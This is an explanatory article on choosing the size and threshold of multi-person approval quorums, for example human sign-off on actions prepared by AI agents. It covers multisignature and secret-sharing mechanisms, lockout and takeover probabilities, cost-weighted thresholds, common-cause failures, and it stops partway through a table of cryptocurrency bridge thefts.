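# Choosing the size and threshold of an approval quorum: collusion, lockout and speed

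## What a quorum is and the three ways it can fail

In security engineering, a quorum is the minimum number of authorised people who must approve an action before it can go ahead. In a committee, the word means the number of members who must be present for a vote to count. A company that requires three executives to sign every cheque uses a quorum. So does a firm that lets an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, draft a bank transfer but not send it until several employees agree.

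Such rules usually take the form m-of-n, where n is the number of people who may approve, called signers, and m is the threshold, the number of approvals an action needs. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, any three of the five signers can authorise an action. If the threshold is low, a few dishonest or hacked signers can push an action through, but if it is high, a few lost keys or signers on holiday can block every action.

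### Four ways to enforce the rule

A written rule cannot stop someone who can carry out the action alone, so a quorum needs a mechanism that blocks the action until the m-th approval arrives.

The most direct way to enforce a quorum is to count signatures. In a multisignature, each signer signs the request with a private key, which produces a number that anyone can check but nobody can forge without the key. A program then counts the valid signatures. Safe, a program that holds funds on the Ethereum blockchain, keeps a list of owners and a threshold. When a transaction arrives, Safe computes a short fingerprint of it, checks that every signer is on the current list, checks each signature, and rejects the transaction if there are fewer valid approvals than the threshold. Because the keys are separate, the record shows who approved, and the rule can require more than a minimum number of signatures.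 *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), gives the example of a signature that is valid only with one signer from each of three roles in an organisation. The count protects only transactions that are subject to it, and Safe's owners can enable modules, add-on programs that execute transactions without any owner signatures.

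Another approach is to divide one secret among the signers. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, and no two groups can share that lock, because together they have at least six members, who must be able to open the cabinet. Secret sharing needs only one share per person. It divides a secret number, such as a cryptographic key, into n shares so that any m of them recover it and m−1 give no information about it. Shamir and George Blakley each published a method in 1979.

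Shamir's method uses the fact that m points determine a polynomial of degree m−1. Suppose the secret is 7 and the threshold is 2. The secret is hidden in a straight line that has height 7 at x = 0 and a random slope, say 4. Each signer gets one point on the line, with heights of 11, 15 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two signers can draw the line through their points and find its height at x = 0, which is 7. A signer alone has only one point, and a line can be drawn from it to any starting height. A threshold of 3 needs a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone with m−1 shares. In Blakley's version with a threshold of 2, the shares are lines that all cross at one point, and the secret is one of that point's coordinates.

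Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but to use the key the signers must combine their shares, and whoever controls the place where they do so briefly has the whole key. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that reads any three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs, and destroys the copy. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes a modern counterpart, in which a separate entry device reassembles the secret and passes only the complete secret to the secure hardware module.

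In a threshold signature, the signers hold shares of one key and jointly produce a single signature without ever assembling the key in one place. Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a common signature method in which the signature on a message is the message raised to a secret power d, modulo a public number. Someone splits d into three parts that add up to d. Each signer raises the message to their own part, and the product of the three results is the ordinary signature, because exponents add when powers multiply. This makes a 3-of-3 quorum; letting any m of n signers suffice takes more elaborate arithmetic. An outsider who checks the signature cannot tell who signed. This protects the signers' privacy, but the firm has to keep its own record of who approved. If one share leaks, the signers can issue fresh shares of the same key, and nobody outside has to change anything. *The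 Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies one such scheme in detail. Wider standards are still being developed. Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited public submissions in January in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, and NIST hosted a third round of preview talks in September and October.

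An approval workflow needs only user accounts and software that holds an operation until enough people approve it, with no special cryptography. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, runs one for sensitive operations on its customers' accounts. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that a request leaves the operation pending while approvers, notified by email, vote in a web portal. The system executes the operation once enough have approved, and no response within 24 hours counts as a rejection. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two, and recommends a threshold below the total. The weak point is the account administrator, who may be able to vote in an approver's place by resetting that approver's credentials. AWS (2026) closed one such route in February by requiring a one-time code sent to the approver's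 registered email address, which helps as long as the administrator cannot read that mailbox.

A quorum's threshold can be lower than the number of approvers listed. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project on that code-hosting site can name up to six users or teams as required reviewers of a software release, but only one of them needs to approve it, which makes this a 1-of-n quorum.

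Whatever the mechanism, the quorum must also control its own settings. If one administrator can edit the threshold of a 3-of-5 quorum, the firm in effect has a 1-of-1 quorum with that administrator as the signer. Safe and AWS's approval teams guard against this by requiring the existing threshold of approvals for any change to the membership or the threshold. AWS applies the same principle to the administrators of its hardware key stores.

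### Why the two margins always sum to n−1

Brandão and colleagues describe a threshold system with two numbers. The first, k, is how many components must take part for the system to work. The second, f, is how many components can fail or be compromised without breaking a given security property. For a k-of-n signature, f depends on the property: it is k−1 for keeping the key secret and at most n−k for remaining able to sign.

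Their k is the threshold m. So a quorum withstands m−1 corrupt signers, which is its collusion resistance, and it can bear n−m absent ones, which is the measure of its availability. Add the two:

(m−1) + (n−m) = n−1

With n fixed, raising the threshold m by one lets the quorum tolerate one more corrupt signer but one fewer absent signer. The total it can tolerate stays the same, so changing m can't improve both.

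The blocking group is the smallest group that can prevent approval by refusing. Its size is n−m+1, one more than the number of absences the quorum can tolerate.

| Quorum | Corrupt signers it withstands (m−1) | Absent signers it withstands (n−m) | Sum (n−1) | Blocking group (n−m+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

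A 1-of-5 quorum gets stuck only if all five signers are gone, but a thief can misuse it by stealing any one of five keys, which makes it worse against theft than a single approver. With a 5-of-5 quorum, an attacker needs all five signers, but one signer on a long flight blocks every approval. Shamir made the same observation about groups in which each member has a veto.

Shamir suggested n = 2m−1 for protecting a key, which gives 3-of-5 or 4-of-7 and withstands as many corrupt signers as absent ones. This suits an organisation that fears a wrong action and a blocked one about equally. Where a wrong action is irreversible and a delay does little harm, 4-of-5 may be better, because it withstands three corrupt signers, though only one absence.

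Shamir made a stronger claim for the even split, that even after accidents destroy m−1 shares and a thief sees m−1 of the remaining m, the owner can still recover the key and the thief cannot. This holds for shares because a thief who copies one leaves the original with its owner, but it fails for people because a corrupt signer can also refuse to sign. For example, if two signers in a 3-of-5 quorum are away and two of the other three are corrupt, the corrupt pair cannot authorise anything but can block everything. A quorum needs n−m ≥ c+a to keep working while c corrupt signers refuse and a others are away, and m ≥ c+1 to stop the corrupt signers acting alone. Together these give n ≥ 2c+a+1, so tolerating two corrupt and two absent signers at once takes seven people, with a threshold of three.

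The margins also shrink as signers drop out. A 3-of-5 quorum that has permanently lost two keys is a 3-of-3 quorum, so any remaining signer can block approval alone. Chaum warned in *How to Keep a Secret Alive* that after such losses the remaining key-holders might gain real power because they could prevent the key's recovery.

Only a larger n improves both margins, as the step from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 does. It also adds two people to train, reach and replace, and two more for an attacker to try. Brandão and colleagues warn that when f is low, the extra targets can make a divided key easier to attack than an undivided one. An attacker who needs any two signers has three pairs to choose from in a 2-of-3 quorum and 190 in a 2-of-20. In the step to 4-of-7, the attacker must win over four people instead of three but can pick them in 35 ways instead of 10. Whether the larger quorum is harder to attack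 therefore depends on how likely each signer is to be compromised, not only on the number of signers.

### Three failures in one firm

Consider a firm whose AI agents prepare payments, software changes and changes to permissions. Each of these is a gated action, which an AI system can prepare but which takes effect only when a quorum approves. Five employees each hold a key for approving these actions, and the firm has to choose the threshold, meaning how many of the five must approve.

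A quorum can fail in three ways. First, it can approve a wrong action. For example, an agent mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and prepares a transfer to a thief, and enough signers are corrupt, hacked or inattentive to release it. Second, it can block a right action, either for as long as enough signers refuse to approve it or, if too many keys are lost, permanently, which is called lockout. Third, it can approve a right action too late. For example, an agent prepares a repair for a security hole at two in the morning, but an intruder uses the hole before the last approval arrives later that morning. Engineers call the first a safety failure and the other two liveness failures.

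The sum rule covers these failures only in part. It counts every signer who is not corrupt as a working check, even one who approves without reading. It doesn't measure time, so five honest signers with working keys can still miss a deadline, and AWS's workflow refuses a request that has not reached quorum after 24 hours. Absent signers can also go unnoticed until they are needed, so AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) offers administrators test approvals to check whether their approvers still respond.

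To quantify the firm's choice, assume that each signer has a 5% chance per year of losing their key and a 2% chance per year of having it compromised by an attacker. Assume also that signers take 30 minutes on average to reply to a request and that reviewing one takes 5 minutes. These four figures are illustrative and don't come from any survey or incident record, so a real firm should replace them with its own.

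## Calculating the risk of collusion and of lost keys

A firm can count how many corrupt or missing signers each quorum can tolerate, but to choose a threshold it must also compare the losses from theft and lockout, which are rarely equal. A payment released to a thief may never be recovered, while the loss from a lockout depends on whether anyone can replace the lost keys. When the approval system runs on the firm's own servers, an engineer can issue new keys and the firm loses a few days. When the keys control funds on a blockchain, nobody can issue new ones, and a lockout costs as much as a theft.

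### Why each kind of decision has its own best threshold

Economists have studied the same trade-off in the design of constitutions. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They considered this from the position of a member who does not yet know which side of future decisions they will be on.

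That member faces two costs. The first, which Buchanan and Tullock call external cost, is the harm the member expects from other people's decisions. It is highest when any one person can act for the whole group. Suppose any resident of a town can order repairs to their own street, and property taxes pay for them. Each resident gets the full benefit but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town repairs far too many streets. Fewer such decisions pass as more people must agree, and under unanimity the external cost is zero because anyone can block a decision.

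The second cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first as more people must agree, because if one person asks too much for their consent, the others can turn to someone else. When nearly everyone must agree, they can't, so each person can hold out for most of the gain, and many worthwhile bargains never happen. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The best threshold depends on the decision. When a group can take away someone's property rights, the external cost stays high until almost everyone must agree, so the best rule is close to unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock's example is zoning, where a change to the permitted use of one plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. A lower threshold suits routine public services. They argue that a simple majority is not special unless one of the cost curves bends sharply at the halfway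 point. Some activities are better left out of collective decision, because even the best rule would cost more than letting people act alone.

A change to permissions deserves a higher threshold than a payment, because a wrong payment loses at most the amount paid, while a wrong change to permissions could let an agent make any number of payments. For very small payments, even a 2-of-5 quorum may take up signers' time worth more than the losses it prevents.

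The constitutional argument leaves out the cost of losing keys. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the cost of deciding as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. Signers have another reason, because a key, unlike a vote, can be lost.

### The yearly chance of each error

The firm assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the signers' risks are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that a certain number of keys will be lost, or that a certain number will be compromised, in that year. The next section examines whether real signers are independent.

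A lockout happens when more than n−m keys are lost, which in a 3-of-5 quorum means at least three. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the probability that three particular signers lose their keys and the other two keep theirs is 0.05³ × 0.95². There are 10 ways to pick the three, so the chance of losing exactly three keys is 0.113%. Including the chances of losing four or five brings the total to 0.116%.

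In general, write x for the chance that a signer loses their key, y for the chance that an attacker compromises it, and C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j signers out of n. Then:

Lockout = sum of C(n, j) × xʲ × (1−x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n−m+1 to n

Takeover = sum of C(n, j) × yʲ × (1−y)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from m to n

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.02, the yearly risks are:

| Quorum | Lockout | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
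| One signer | 5% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 1-of-5 | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.38% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.00008% |
| 5-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.0000003% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.0005% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.000006% |

A 3-of-5 quorum is about 43 times less likely than a single signer to lock the firm out and about 258 times less likely to be taken over by an attacker. Raising the threshold further reduces the risk of takeover but greatly increases the risk of lockout. At 4-of-5, a lockout is about 20 times as likely as at 3-of-5, and at 5-of-5 it is more than four times as likely as with one signer.

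The table also shows whether 4-of-7 is harder to attack than 3-of-5, which counting groups of signers left open. It is harder if the signers are independent and equally careful, and each has less than a 50% risk of compromise. The two additional signers must be about as careful as the first five, though. If all seven had a 4% risk instead of 2%, the chance of takeover would be 0.0081%, slightly higher than for 3-of-5 with signers at 2%.

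The lockout column is calculated as if nobody replaces a lost key during the year, which overstates the risk for a firm that replaces keys promptly. It also treats a compromised signer as still able to sign, which understates the risk if the attacker takes the key away, as a thief does with a stolen hardware device. In that case, 7% of keys become unavailable each year instead of 5%, and the lockout risk of a 3-of-5 quorum rises from 0.12% to 0.31%.

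### Weighing the two errors by what they cost

To compare thresholds, we multiply the probability of each error by its cost and add the results. The table gives the expected loss per year for a quorum of five, assuming that a lockout costs the firm $100,000 in delay and repair work and that a takeover costs either 10 or 1,000 times as much.

| Threshold | Takeover costs $1 million | Takeover costs $100 million |
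|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | $3,845 | $384,241 |
| 3-of-5 | $193 | $7,878 |
| 4-of-5 | $2,260 | $2,338 |
| 5-of-5 | $22,622 | $22,622 |

A 3-of-5 quorum is best by a wide margin at 10 times, and 4-of-5 is best at 1,000 times. A 5-of-5 quorum is worse than 4-of-5 in both columns, because its lockouts alone cost more than $22,000 a year.

The point at which the best threshold changes can be found without working out the whole table, because raising the threshold from 3 to 4 changes the outcome in only two cases. If exactly two of the five signers have lost their keys (a probability of 2.14%), the higher threshold causes a lockout. If exactly three keys are compromised (0.0077%), it prevents a takeover. The first case is about 279 times as likely as the second, so the higher threshold is worth having when a takeover costs more than 279 times as much as a lockout.

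The same reasoning works for any step from m to m+1. There are as many ways to choose m signers as to choose the n−m who are left, so the counts cancel and the break-even cost ratio is

xⁿ⁻ᵐ × (1−x)ᵐ ÷ (yᵐ × (1−y)ⁿ⁻ᵐ)

Raising m by one multiplies this ratio by (1−x)(1−y) ÷ xy, which is 931 with the firm's figures. With five signers, the best threshold rises from 2 to 3 when a takeover costs 0.3 times as much as a lockout, from 3 to 4 at 279 times, and from 4 to 5 at about 260,000 times.

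The firm therefore does not need a precise estimate of the costs, because any ratio of takeover cost to lockout cost between 0.3 and 279 leads to the same choice. It does need to know roughly how likely a compromise is, because that greatly changes the boundaries. At a 4% yearly risk of compromise, 4-of-5 becomes better than 3-of-5 when a takeover costs 36 times as much as a lockout. At a 1% risk, a takeover must cost about 2,190 times as much. A firm whose takeovers cost 1,000 times as much as its lockouts should choose 4-of-5 at a 2% risk, and 3-of-5 if better devices reduce the risk to 1%.

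The cost ratio also depends on whether the firm can recover from a lockout. If an engineer can issue new keys, a lockout costs little, so the ratio is high and a high threshold makes sense. If the keys guard funds that nobody can recover, collusion and lockout cost about the same, so the ratio is close to 1, which favours 3-of-5.

A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000. A firm that could not survive a takeover should therefore count it as a loss well above the amount stolen.

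### Searching for the best rule instead of assuming m-of-n

An m-of-n rule treats every signer alike, which may not be the best arrangement. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) compares every possible rule for up to five keys. Each key is independently safe, lost, leaked (the owner and an attacker both have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it), with a given probability for each state. A rule fails if the owner can't satisfy it or an attacker can. The two failures count equally, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.

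With two keys, it is sometimes best to use only one. Accepting either key is better than using one only if the chance of loss exceeds the chance of a leak by more than the chance of theft. Requiring both is better only if the chance of a leak exceeds the chance of loss by more than the chance of theft. If neither condition holds, the second key adds more risk than protection.

With three keys, 2-of-3 is best over a wide range of realistic probabilities. With four keys and no risk of theft, 2-of-4 is generally best when losses are more likely than leaks, and 3-of-4 when leaks are more likely.

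Theft both takes a key from its owner and gives it to an attacker. If theft is the only danger, a fourth key adds nothing to three. Two thefts defeat a 2-of-3 quorum. They also defeat 2-of-4, because the thief then has enough keys to approve, and 3-of-4, because the owner has too few left. With four keys and a small chance of theft, Eyal found that the best rule is often lopsided. It accepts one particular key together with any other, or the other three keys together. This is equivalent to a 3-of-5 quorum in which one of four people has two votes.

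In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) extended the search to more keys, where checking every rule is infeasible. They proved that no rule is best for all probabilities. Given any two different rules, excluding those that accept everyone or no one, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. A firm must therefore estimate how its keys fail before it can find the right threshold.

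Their algorithm starts from the most likely situations and builds a rule that handles as many of them as it can, which avoids checking every rule. This works because a few situations with few faults account for most of the probability. With seven keys, each with a 5% chance of loss, 3% of leakage and 1% of theft, 14,197 situations leave the owner at least one safe key, but the 50 most likely account for over 91% of the probability. Results from the algorithm also showed that adding a few easily lost credentials, such as a password that nobody has written down, can make a wallet with good keys orders of magnitude less likely to fail. A credential that is easy to lose can still be hard to steal, so a good rule can use it to guard against theft.

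These methods need failure rates that hardly anyone has measured. Eyal called studies of how often people lose and leak keys "critically missing".

### A formula for the best threshold

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, took a different route and derived a formula. They replace m and n with the single fraction τ = m/n, so that 3-of-5 is 0.6. Let p(τ) be the probability that the owner can reach the threshold and q(τ) the probability that an attacker can. If the owner cannot reach it, the owner loses the full value V, whether or not the attacker can. If both can, each has an even chance of getting the funds, so the expected loss is V/2. The expected loss is

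(V/2) × p(τ) × q(τ) + V × (1 − p(τ))

To get a solution they assume simple curves, p = 1 − (a/2)τ² and q = 1 − (b/2)τ². Both start at 1 when the threshold is zero and fall as it rises. The number a measures how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner, and b how quickly it shuts out the attacker. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives abτ² − a − b + 2a = 0, and so

τ = √((b − a) ÷ ab)

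The result requires b to be larger than a, meaning that a higher threshold must hurt the attacker more than the owner. For the values they plot, a = 1 and b = 2.5, the formula gives √0.6, or about 0.775. The closest quorum of five is 4-of-5. The formula printed in their appendix has an extra 2 under the root and would give 0.55, but the equation just above it leads to the version without the 2.

Surprisingly, the formula also implies that making keys safer justifies a higher threshold rather than a lower one. Ray and Saraswathi state this as a corollary and argue that keeping keys in a safe lowers the expected loss from an attack, which makes a high threshold "cheaper".

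This does not hold for the firm's signers. Halving the risk of compromise from 2% to 1% moved the boundary between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 from 279 to about 2,190, which favours the lower threshold. Eyal's results are consistent with this, since they favour a high threshold when leaks are common.

The disagreement comes from what b means. In the formula, the benefit of a slightly higher threshold is proportional to b, so raising b makes each additional signature more effective against the attacker. With real keys, requiring one more signature helps only if the attacker holds exactly m keys. Better protection makes that less likely, so it reduces the benefit of the extra signature.

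The other half of the corollary does hold. Ray and Saraswathi find that keys that are harder to lose also justify a higher threshold, and in the binomial calculation, halving the chance of loss to 2.5% lowers the boundary from 279 to about 75.

The formula's results are not forecasts either. At the optimum for a = 1 and b = 2.5, the owner has a 30% chance of being locked out and the attacker has a 25% chance of having enough keys, for an expected loss of 39% of the funds. By comparison, the firm's 3-of-5 quorum has a lockout risk of 0.12% a year. The attacker's probability becomes negative above a threshold of about 0.89, and it is −25% for a 5-of-5 quorum. If a falls to 0.5, the formula gives an optimal threshold of 126% of the signers.

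Two simplifications matter more for anyone setting a quorum. Ray and Saraswathi treat quorums with the same fraction, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equivalent and leave the difference to later research. With the firm's figures, 4-of-6 is about three times less likely than 2-of-3 to end in a lockout and about 500 times less likely to fall to an attacker. The loss function also sets the cost of a contested wallet at V/2 and of a lockout at V, so it cannot represent a takeover that costs 10 or 1,000 times as much as a lockout.

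They also assume that the owner's and the attacker's chances are independent. A reader questioned this in a Delving Bitcoin forum thread about the paper, *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, and the reply accepted that the two are linked because both depend on the same keys. The reply also said that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work had determined the best threshold statistically. This overlooks Eyal's study from four years before.

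The formula can still show which way a change moves the threshold, as long as the reader checks what "safer" means. The binomial table is better for choosing between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 because it uses quantities that a firm can estimate. Ray and Saraswathi's other results, on thresholds that fall over time, are relevant to recovery from lockout.

### Why the threshold should be more than half

Choosing the threshold with the lowest expected loss can also give one that is too low, because separate groups of signers can approve conflicting orders. With four signers and equal costs, the firm's expected loss is lowest at 2-of-4, since a key is more likely to be lost than compromised. But under 2-of-4, Ana and Ben can approve an order to give a contractor access while Chloe and Dev approve an order to remove it. Both orders are valid, and neither pair needs to know about the other.

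This can't happen if any two approving groups must share a member. Two groups of m people drawn from n have at least 2m−n members in common, so the condition is

2m > n

In distributed computing, a collection of groups in which any two share at least one member is called a quorum system. *Quorum Systems* states that if an operation occurs in two quorums, "at least one party observes both." If two groups in a 3-of-5 quorum are each asked to approve an order, at least one person sees both orders and can object.

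At least one shared member has to be honest, though, because a corrupt one can sign both orders. If c signers are corrupt, the overlap must be at least c + 1 to guarantee that it includes an honest signer, which means 2m − n > c. A 3-of-5 quorum has an overlap of one, so it does not withstand even one corrupt signer. A 4-of-5 quorum has an overlap of three and withstands two. This standard is stricter than collusion resistance, by which a 3-of-5 quorum withstands two corrupt signers, because here honest people on both sides unknowingly help the corrupt signer by approving conflicting orders.

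The rule matters most where signers work from separate copies of the records or sign orders offline. If a system puts all approved orders in one sequence, it is at least clear which came last, although the contractor may have copied files in the meantime. The rule matters less for a quorum that can only do one thing, such as freeze an account, because two orders to freeze do not contradict each other.

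### How practitioners' rules compare

People who run multisignature wallets mostly rely on rules of thumb. The Security Alliance (SEAL) publishes an open-source library of security practices for cryptocurrency organisations. Its guide *Secure Multisig Best Practices*, by engn33r, Piña and colleagues, calls for at least three signers, a threshold of 50%, and seven or more signers for wallets that hold over $1 million. It warns against requiring every signer to approve, since one lost key would then lock up the funds for good. It also calls for high-value wallets to have at least one required signer from outside the organisation. Squads' *Multisig Best Practices*, the documentation of a multisignature product, advises against a threshold of one and against 5-of-5.

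The warnings against extreme thresholds are consistent with the calculation. With the firm's figures, an attacker gains control of a 1-of-5 quorum in nearly 10% of years, and a 5-of-5 quorum locks up in 22.6% of years.

SEAL's more detailed guidance sets a different rule for each kind of decision, as Buchanan and Tullock recommended. In *Planning & Classification*, Patka, Arone and colleagues rate each wallet by the damage a failure would cause and by how fast it must respond, then give example thresholds. The table adds the yearly risks under the firm's figures and the range of takeover-to-lockout cost ratios for which each threshold is best for its number of signers.

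| Use | Threshold | Lockout | Takeover | Best when a takeover costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency freeze | 2-of-4 | 0.05% | 0.23% | 0.006 to 6 times a lockout |
| Tightly limited trading | 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.12 to 115 times |
| Small treasury | 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.3 to 279 times |
| Large treasury | 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.0005% | 0.7 to 676 times |
| Upgrades to core software | 7-of-9 | 0.84% | Almost nil | Over 1.5 million times |

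The middle three are good choices over a very wide range of costs, which helps explain why they are so common. They also follow Shamir's formula n = 2m−1 and satisfy the overlap rule.

The 2-of-4 quorum suits an emergency freeze because a wrong freeze does far less damage than a theft, even though this quorum has the highest takeover risk in the table and allows two separate pairs to act. engn33r and colleagues recommend that an emergency path be able only to pause a system, not to move funds or change its software. If the wallet could also move funds, 2-of-4 would be a poor choice, but it would still meet SEAL's 50% minimum. A safer rule would require more than half of the signers.

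The 7-of-9 quorum for upgrades is hard to justify by this calculation. It has a higher lockout risk than 2-of-3, and with independent signers, 5-of-9 or 6-of-9 would have a lower expected loss unless a takeover cost more than 1.5 million times as much as a lockout. Choosing 7-of-9 needs another justification, such as the risk of an attack that reaches several signers at once.

SEAL's rules also conflict in one place. Patka and colleagues suggest 3-of-5 for a wallet that allocates capital under time pressure, and class the wallet as high impact, which means an exposure of $1 million to $10 million. The rule of seven signers above $1 million would exclude that quorum. SEAL allows exceptions, and its *SFC*, a checklist for multisignature operations, calls for a written justification, an expiry date and compensating controls for each one. None of this guidance includes failure rates, so a firm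 can't use it to work out how much safety a fifth or seventh signer adds.

The firm can use its own figures to work out whether adding signers is worthwhile. If a takeover costs 10 times as much as a lockout, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 reduces the expected loss from $193 to $25 a year, a saving too small to pay for training two more people. If a takeover costs 1,000 times as much, going from 4-of-5 to 5-of-7 reduces the expected loss from $2,338 to $382 a year, which may justify two more signers. The firm therefore has little reason to go beyond 3-of-5 for ordinary payments, but it should consider 4-of-5 or 5-of-7 for changes to permissions. Both savings depend on the new signers' keys failing independently of the first five.

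## Checking whether the signers would fail together

The formulas for takeover and lockout multiply the signers' risks together, which is valid only if one signer's failure makes no other signer's failure more likely. Signers often work for the same employer, use the same model of device and read requests on the same screen, so an attacker who compromises any one of these may gain several approvals at once.

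### What one shared weakness costs

Suppose that, on top of each signer's own 2% risk, there is a 1% chance per year of an event that compromises every signer, such as a malicious update to the program in which they approve requests. The takeover risk of a 3-of-5 quorum rises from 0.008% to 1.008% a year, and that of a 5-of-5 quorum from almost nothing to 1.000%. The risk for a 4-of-7 quorum is about the same, at 1.001%. A single signer would have a risk of 2.98%, so the 3-of-5 quorum is about three times safer than one signer, compared with 258 times safer when signers fail independently.

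A shared event of this kind shouldn't change the firm's threshold, because it defeats every threshold equally. With the event included, 4-of-5 becomes better than 3-of-5 when a takeover costs 282 times as much as a lockout, compared with 279 times without the event. The event does change where the firm should spend its money. If a takeover costs $100 million, raising the threshold from three to four saves about $5,500 a year, while halving the chance of the shared event saves about $500,000.

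The threshold matters again when the event reaches only some of the signers. Suppose Ana and Ben keep their keys on one shared computer, and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of breaking into it. The attacker then needs that computer and any one of the other three signers, or else all three of the others. The takeover risk of the 3-of-5 quorum is

0.02 × (1 − 0.98³) + 0.98 × 0.02³ = 0.12%

This risk is about fifteen times the 0.008% for independent signers and exactly that of a 2-of-3 quorum, so the firm's last two signers add no protection against theft. A 4-of-5 quorum with the same flaw has a risk of 0.0024%, and it becomes the better choice once a takeover costs about 18 times as much as a lockout.

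### The beta-factor model

Engineers faced this problem in nuclear power stations, where one flood or maintenance mistake could disable several backup pumps together. In the 1970s Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer, proposed what is now called the beta-factor model to account for it. The model assumes that a fraction β of each part's failure risk comes from common causes, which disable every part at once, and that the rest comes from causes that disable only that part.

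For a quorum, let y again be each signer's yearly risk of compromise, and let B(p) be the earlier takeover formula with p in place of y. Then

Takeover = βy + (1 − βy) × B((1 − β)y)

With y at 2%, even a small β dominates the result.

| Share of risk from common causes (β) | 3-of-5 takeover | 4-of-5 takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| 1% | 0.028% | 0.020% |
| 10% | 0.206% | 0.200% |

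At a β of 10%, a fourth approval removes about 3% of the takeover risk and makes a lockout about 20 times as likely.

Engineers using IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, estimate β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, by scoring how well they have separated and varied the parts. This gives values between 0.5% and 10% for hardware. These are probably too low for signers, because an attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses the signers share, while a flood that disables several pumps does not. In the example with a 1% event on top of a 2% individual risk, β is about a third.

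The model's main simplification is that a cause of failure affects either one signer or all of them, so it can't represent the computer Ana and Ben share. Later models in reliability engineering give separate probabilities to events that affect two parts, three parts and so on, but they need more data than a firm will have about five people.

In the model, a firm can reduce its takeover risk by giving signers different devices, even if each device is much easier to compromise. Suppose five unrelated devices raise each signer's chance of being compromised from 2% to 10% a year. The 3-of-5 takeover risk would be 0.86%, still below the 1.008% for safer devices that share one weakness. Brandão and colleagues similarly note that a threshold scheme for divided keys can be more secure even if its components are individually easier to compromise, for example where they are also easier to patch.

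### Counting separate compromises

Few people can estimate β for a group of signers. An easier approach is to find the smallest number of separate compromises that would give an attacker m approvals, and to treat that number as the real threshold.

The firm first lists whatever two or more signers have in common: their employer, manager, office, approval software, device maker, the administrator who can reset their passwords, the country whose courts can compel them, and the source from which they learn what a request contains. Beside each item, it writes the signers an attacker could compromise through it. Then it looks for the smallest set of items that would let an attacker compromise m signers, the number needed to approve a request. Reliability engineers call such a set a minimal cut set. With five signers, the firm can find it by hand.

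Suppose the firm's list looks like this, with Elif as an outside accountant:

| Shared item | Signers it could deliver |
|---|---|
| Approval website | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Elif |
| Model of signing device | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Manager | Ana, Ben |
| Contractor who maintains the laptops | Chloe, Dev |

The quorum requires three approvals, but an attacker who compromises the website can get them from every signer. If the signers begin to check each request in a second, separately built program, one compromise is still enough, because three of them use the same device model and a flaw in it would expose all three. Once Chloe changes to another make of device, no single compromise gives the attacker more than two approvals, so the attacker needs two compromises to reach the threshold.

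Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 would still let an attacker take over by compromising two targets, because the manager and the contractor together provide four signers. But the attacker would need that specific pair, whereas any two of the manager, the contractor and Elif are enough under 3-of-5. If each target has a 2% risk of compromise, the takeover risk is 0.12% for 3-of-5 and 0.04% for 4-of-5. The second figure is about 500 times what the formula for independent signers gives.

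Any group of signers shares something, if only a country or a language, so a long enough list of shared items always gives a count of one. The firm has to leave out items that its likely attackers couldn't use. For example, a court order can reach every signer in one country, which matters to an organisation that fears its government but hardly matters to a firm that fears invoice fraud. The count also treats hard and easy compromises alike, so the firm should use it alongside rough probabilities.

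### Five thefts in which one failure was enough

Attackers have tested this against large sums on cryptocurrency bridges, which hold assets on one blockchain to back tokens on another, and on exchanges.

| Case | Approvals needed | Loss | What failed | Separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | About $625 million | One company's systems | 1 |
| Harmony's Horizon, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | About $100 million | One organisation's key storage | 1 |
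| Multichain, July 2023 | Threshold signature | Over $125 million | Servers under one cloud account | 1 |
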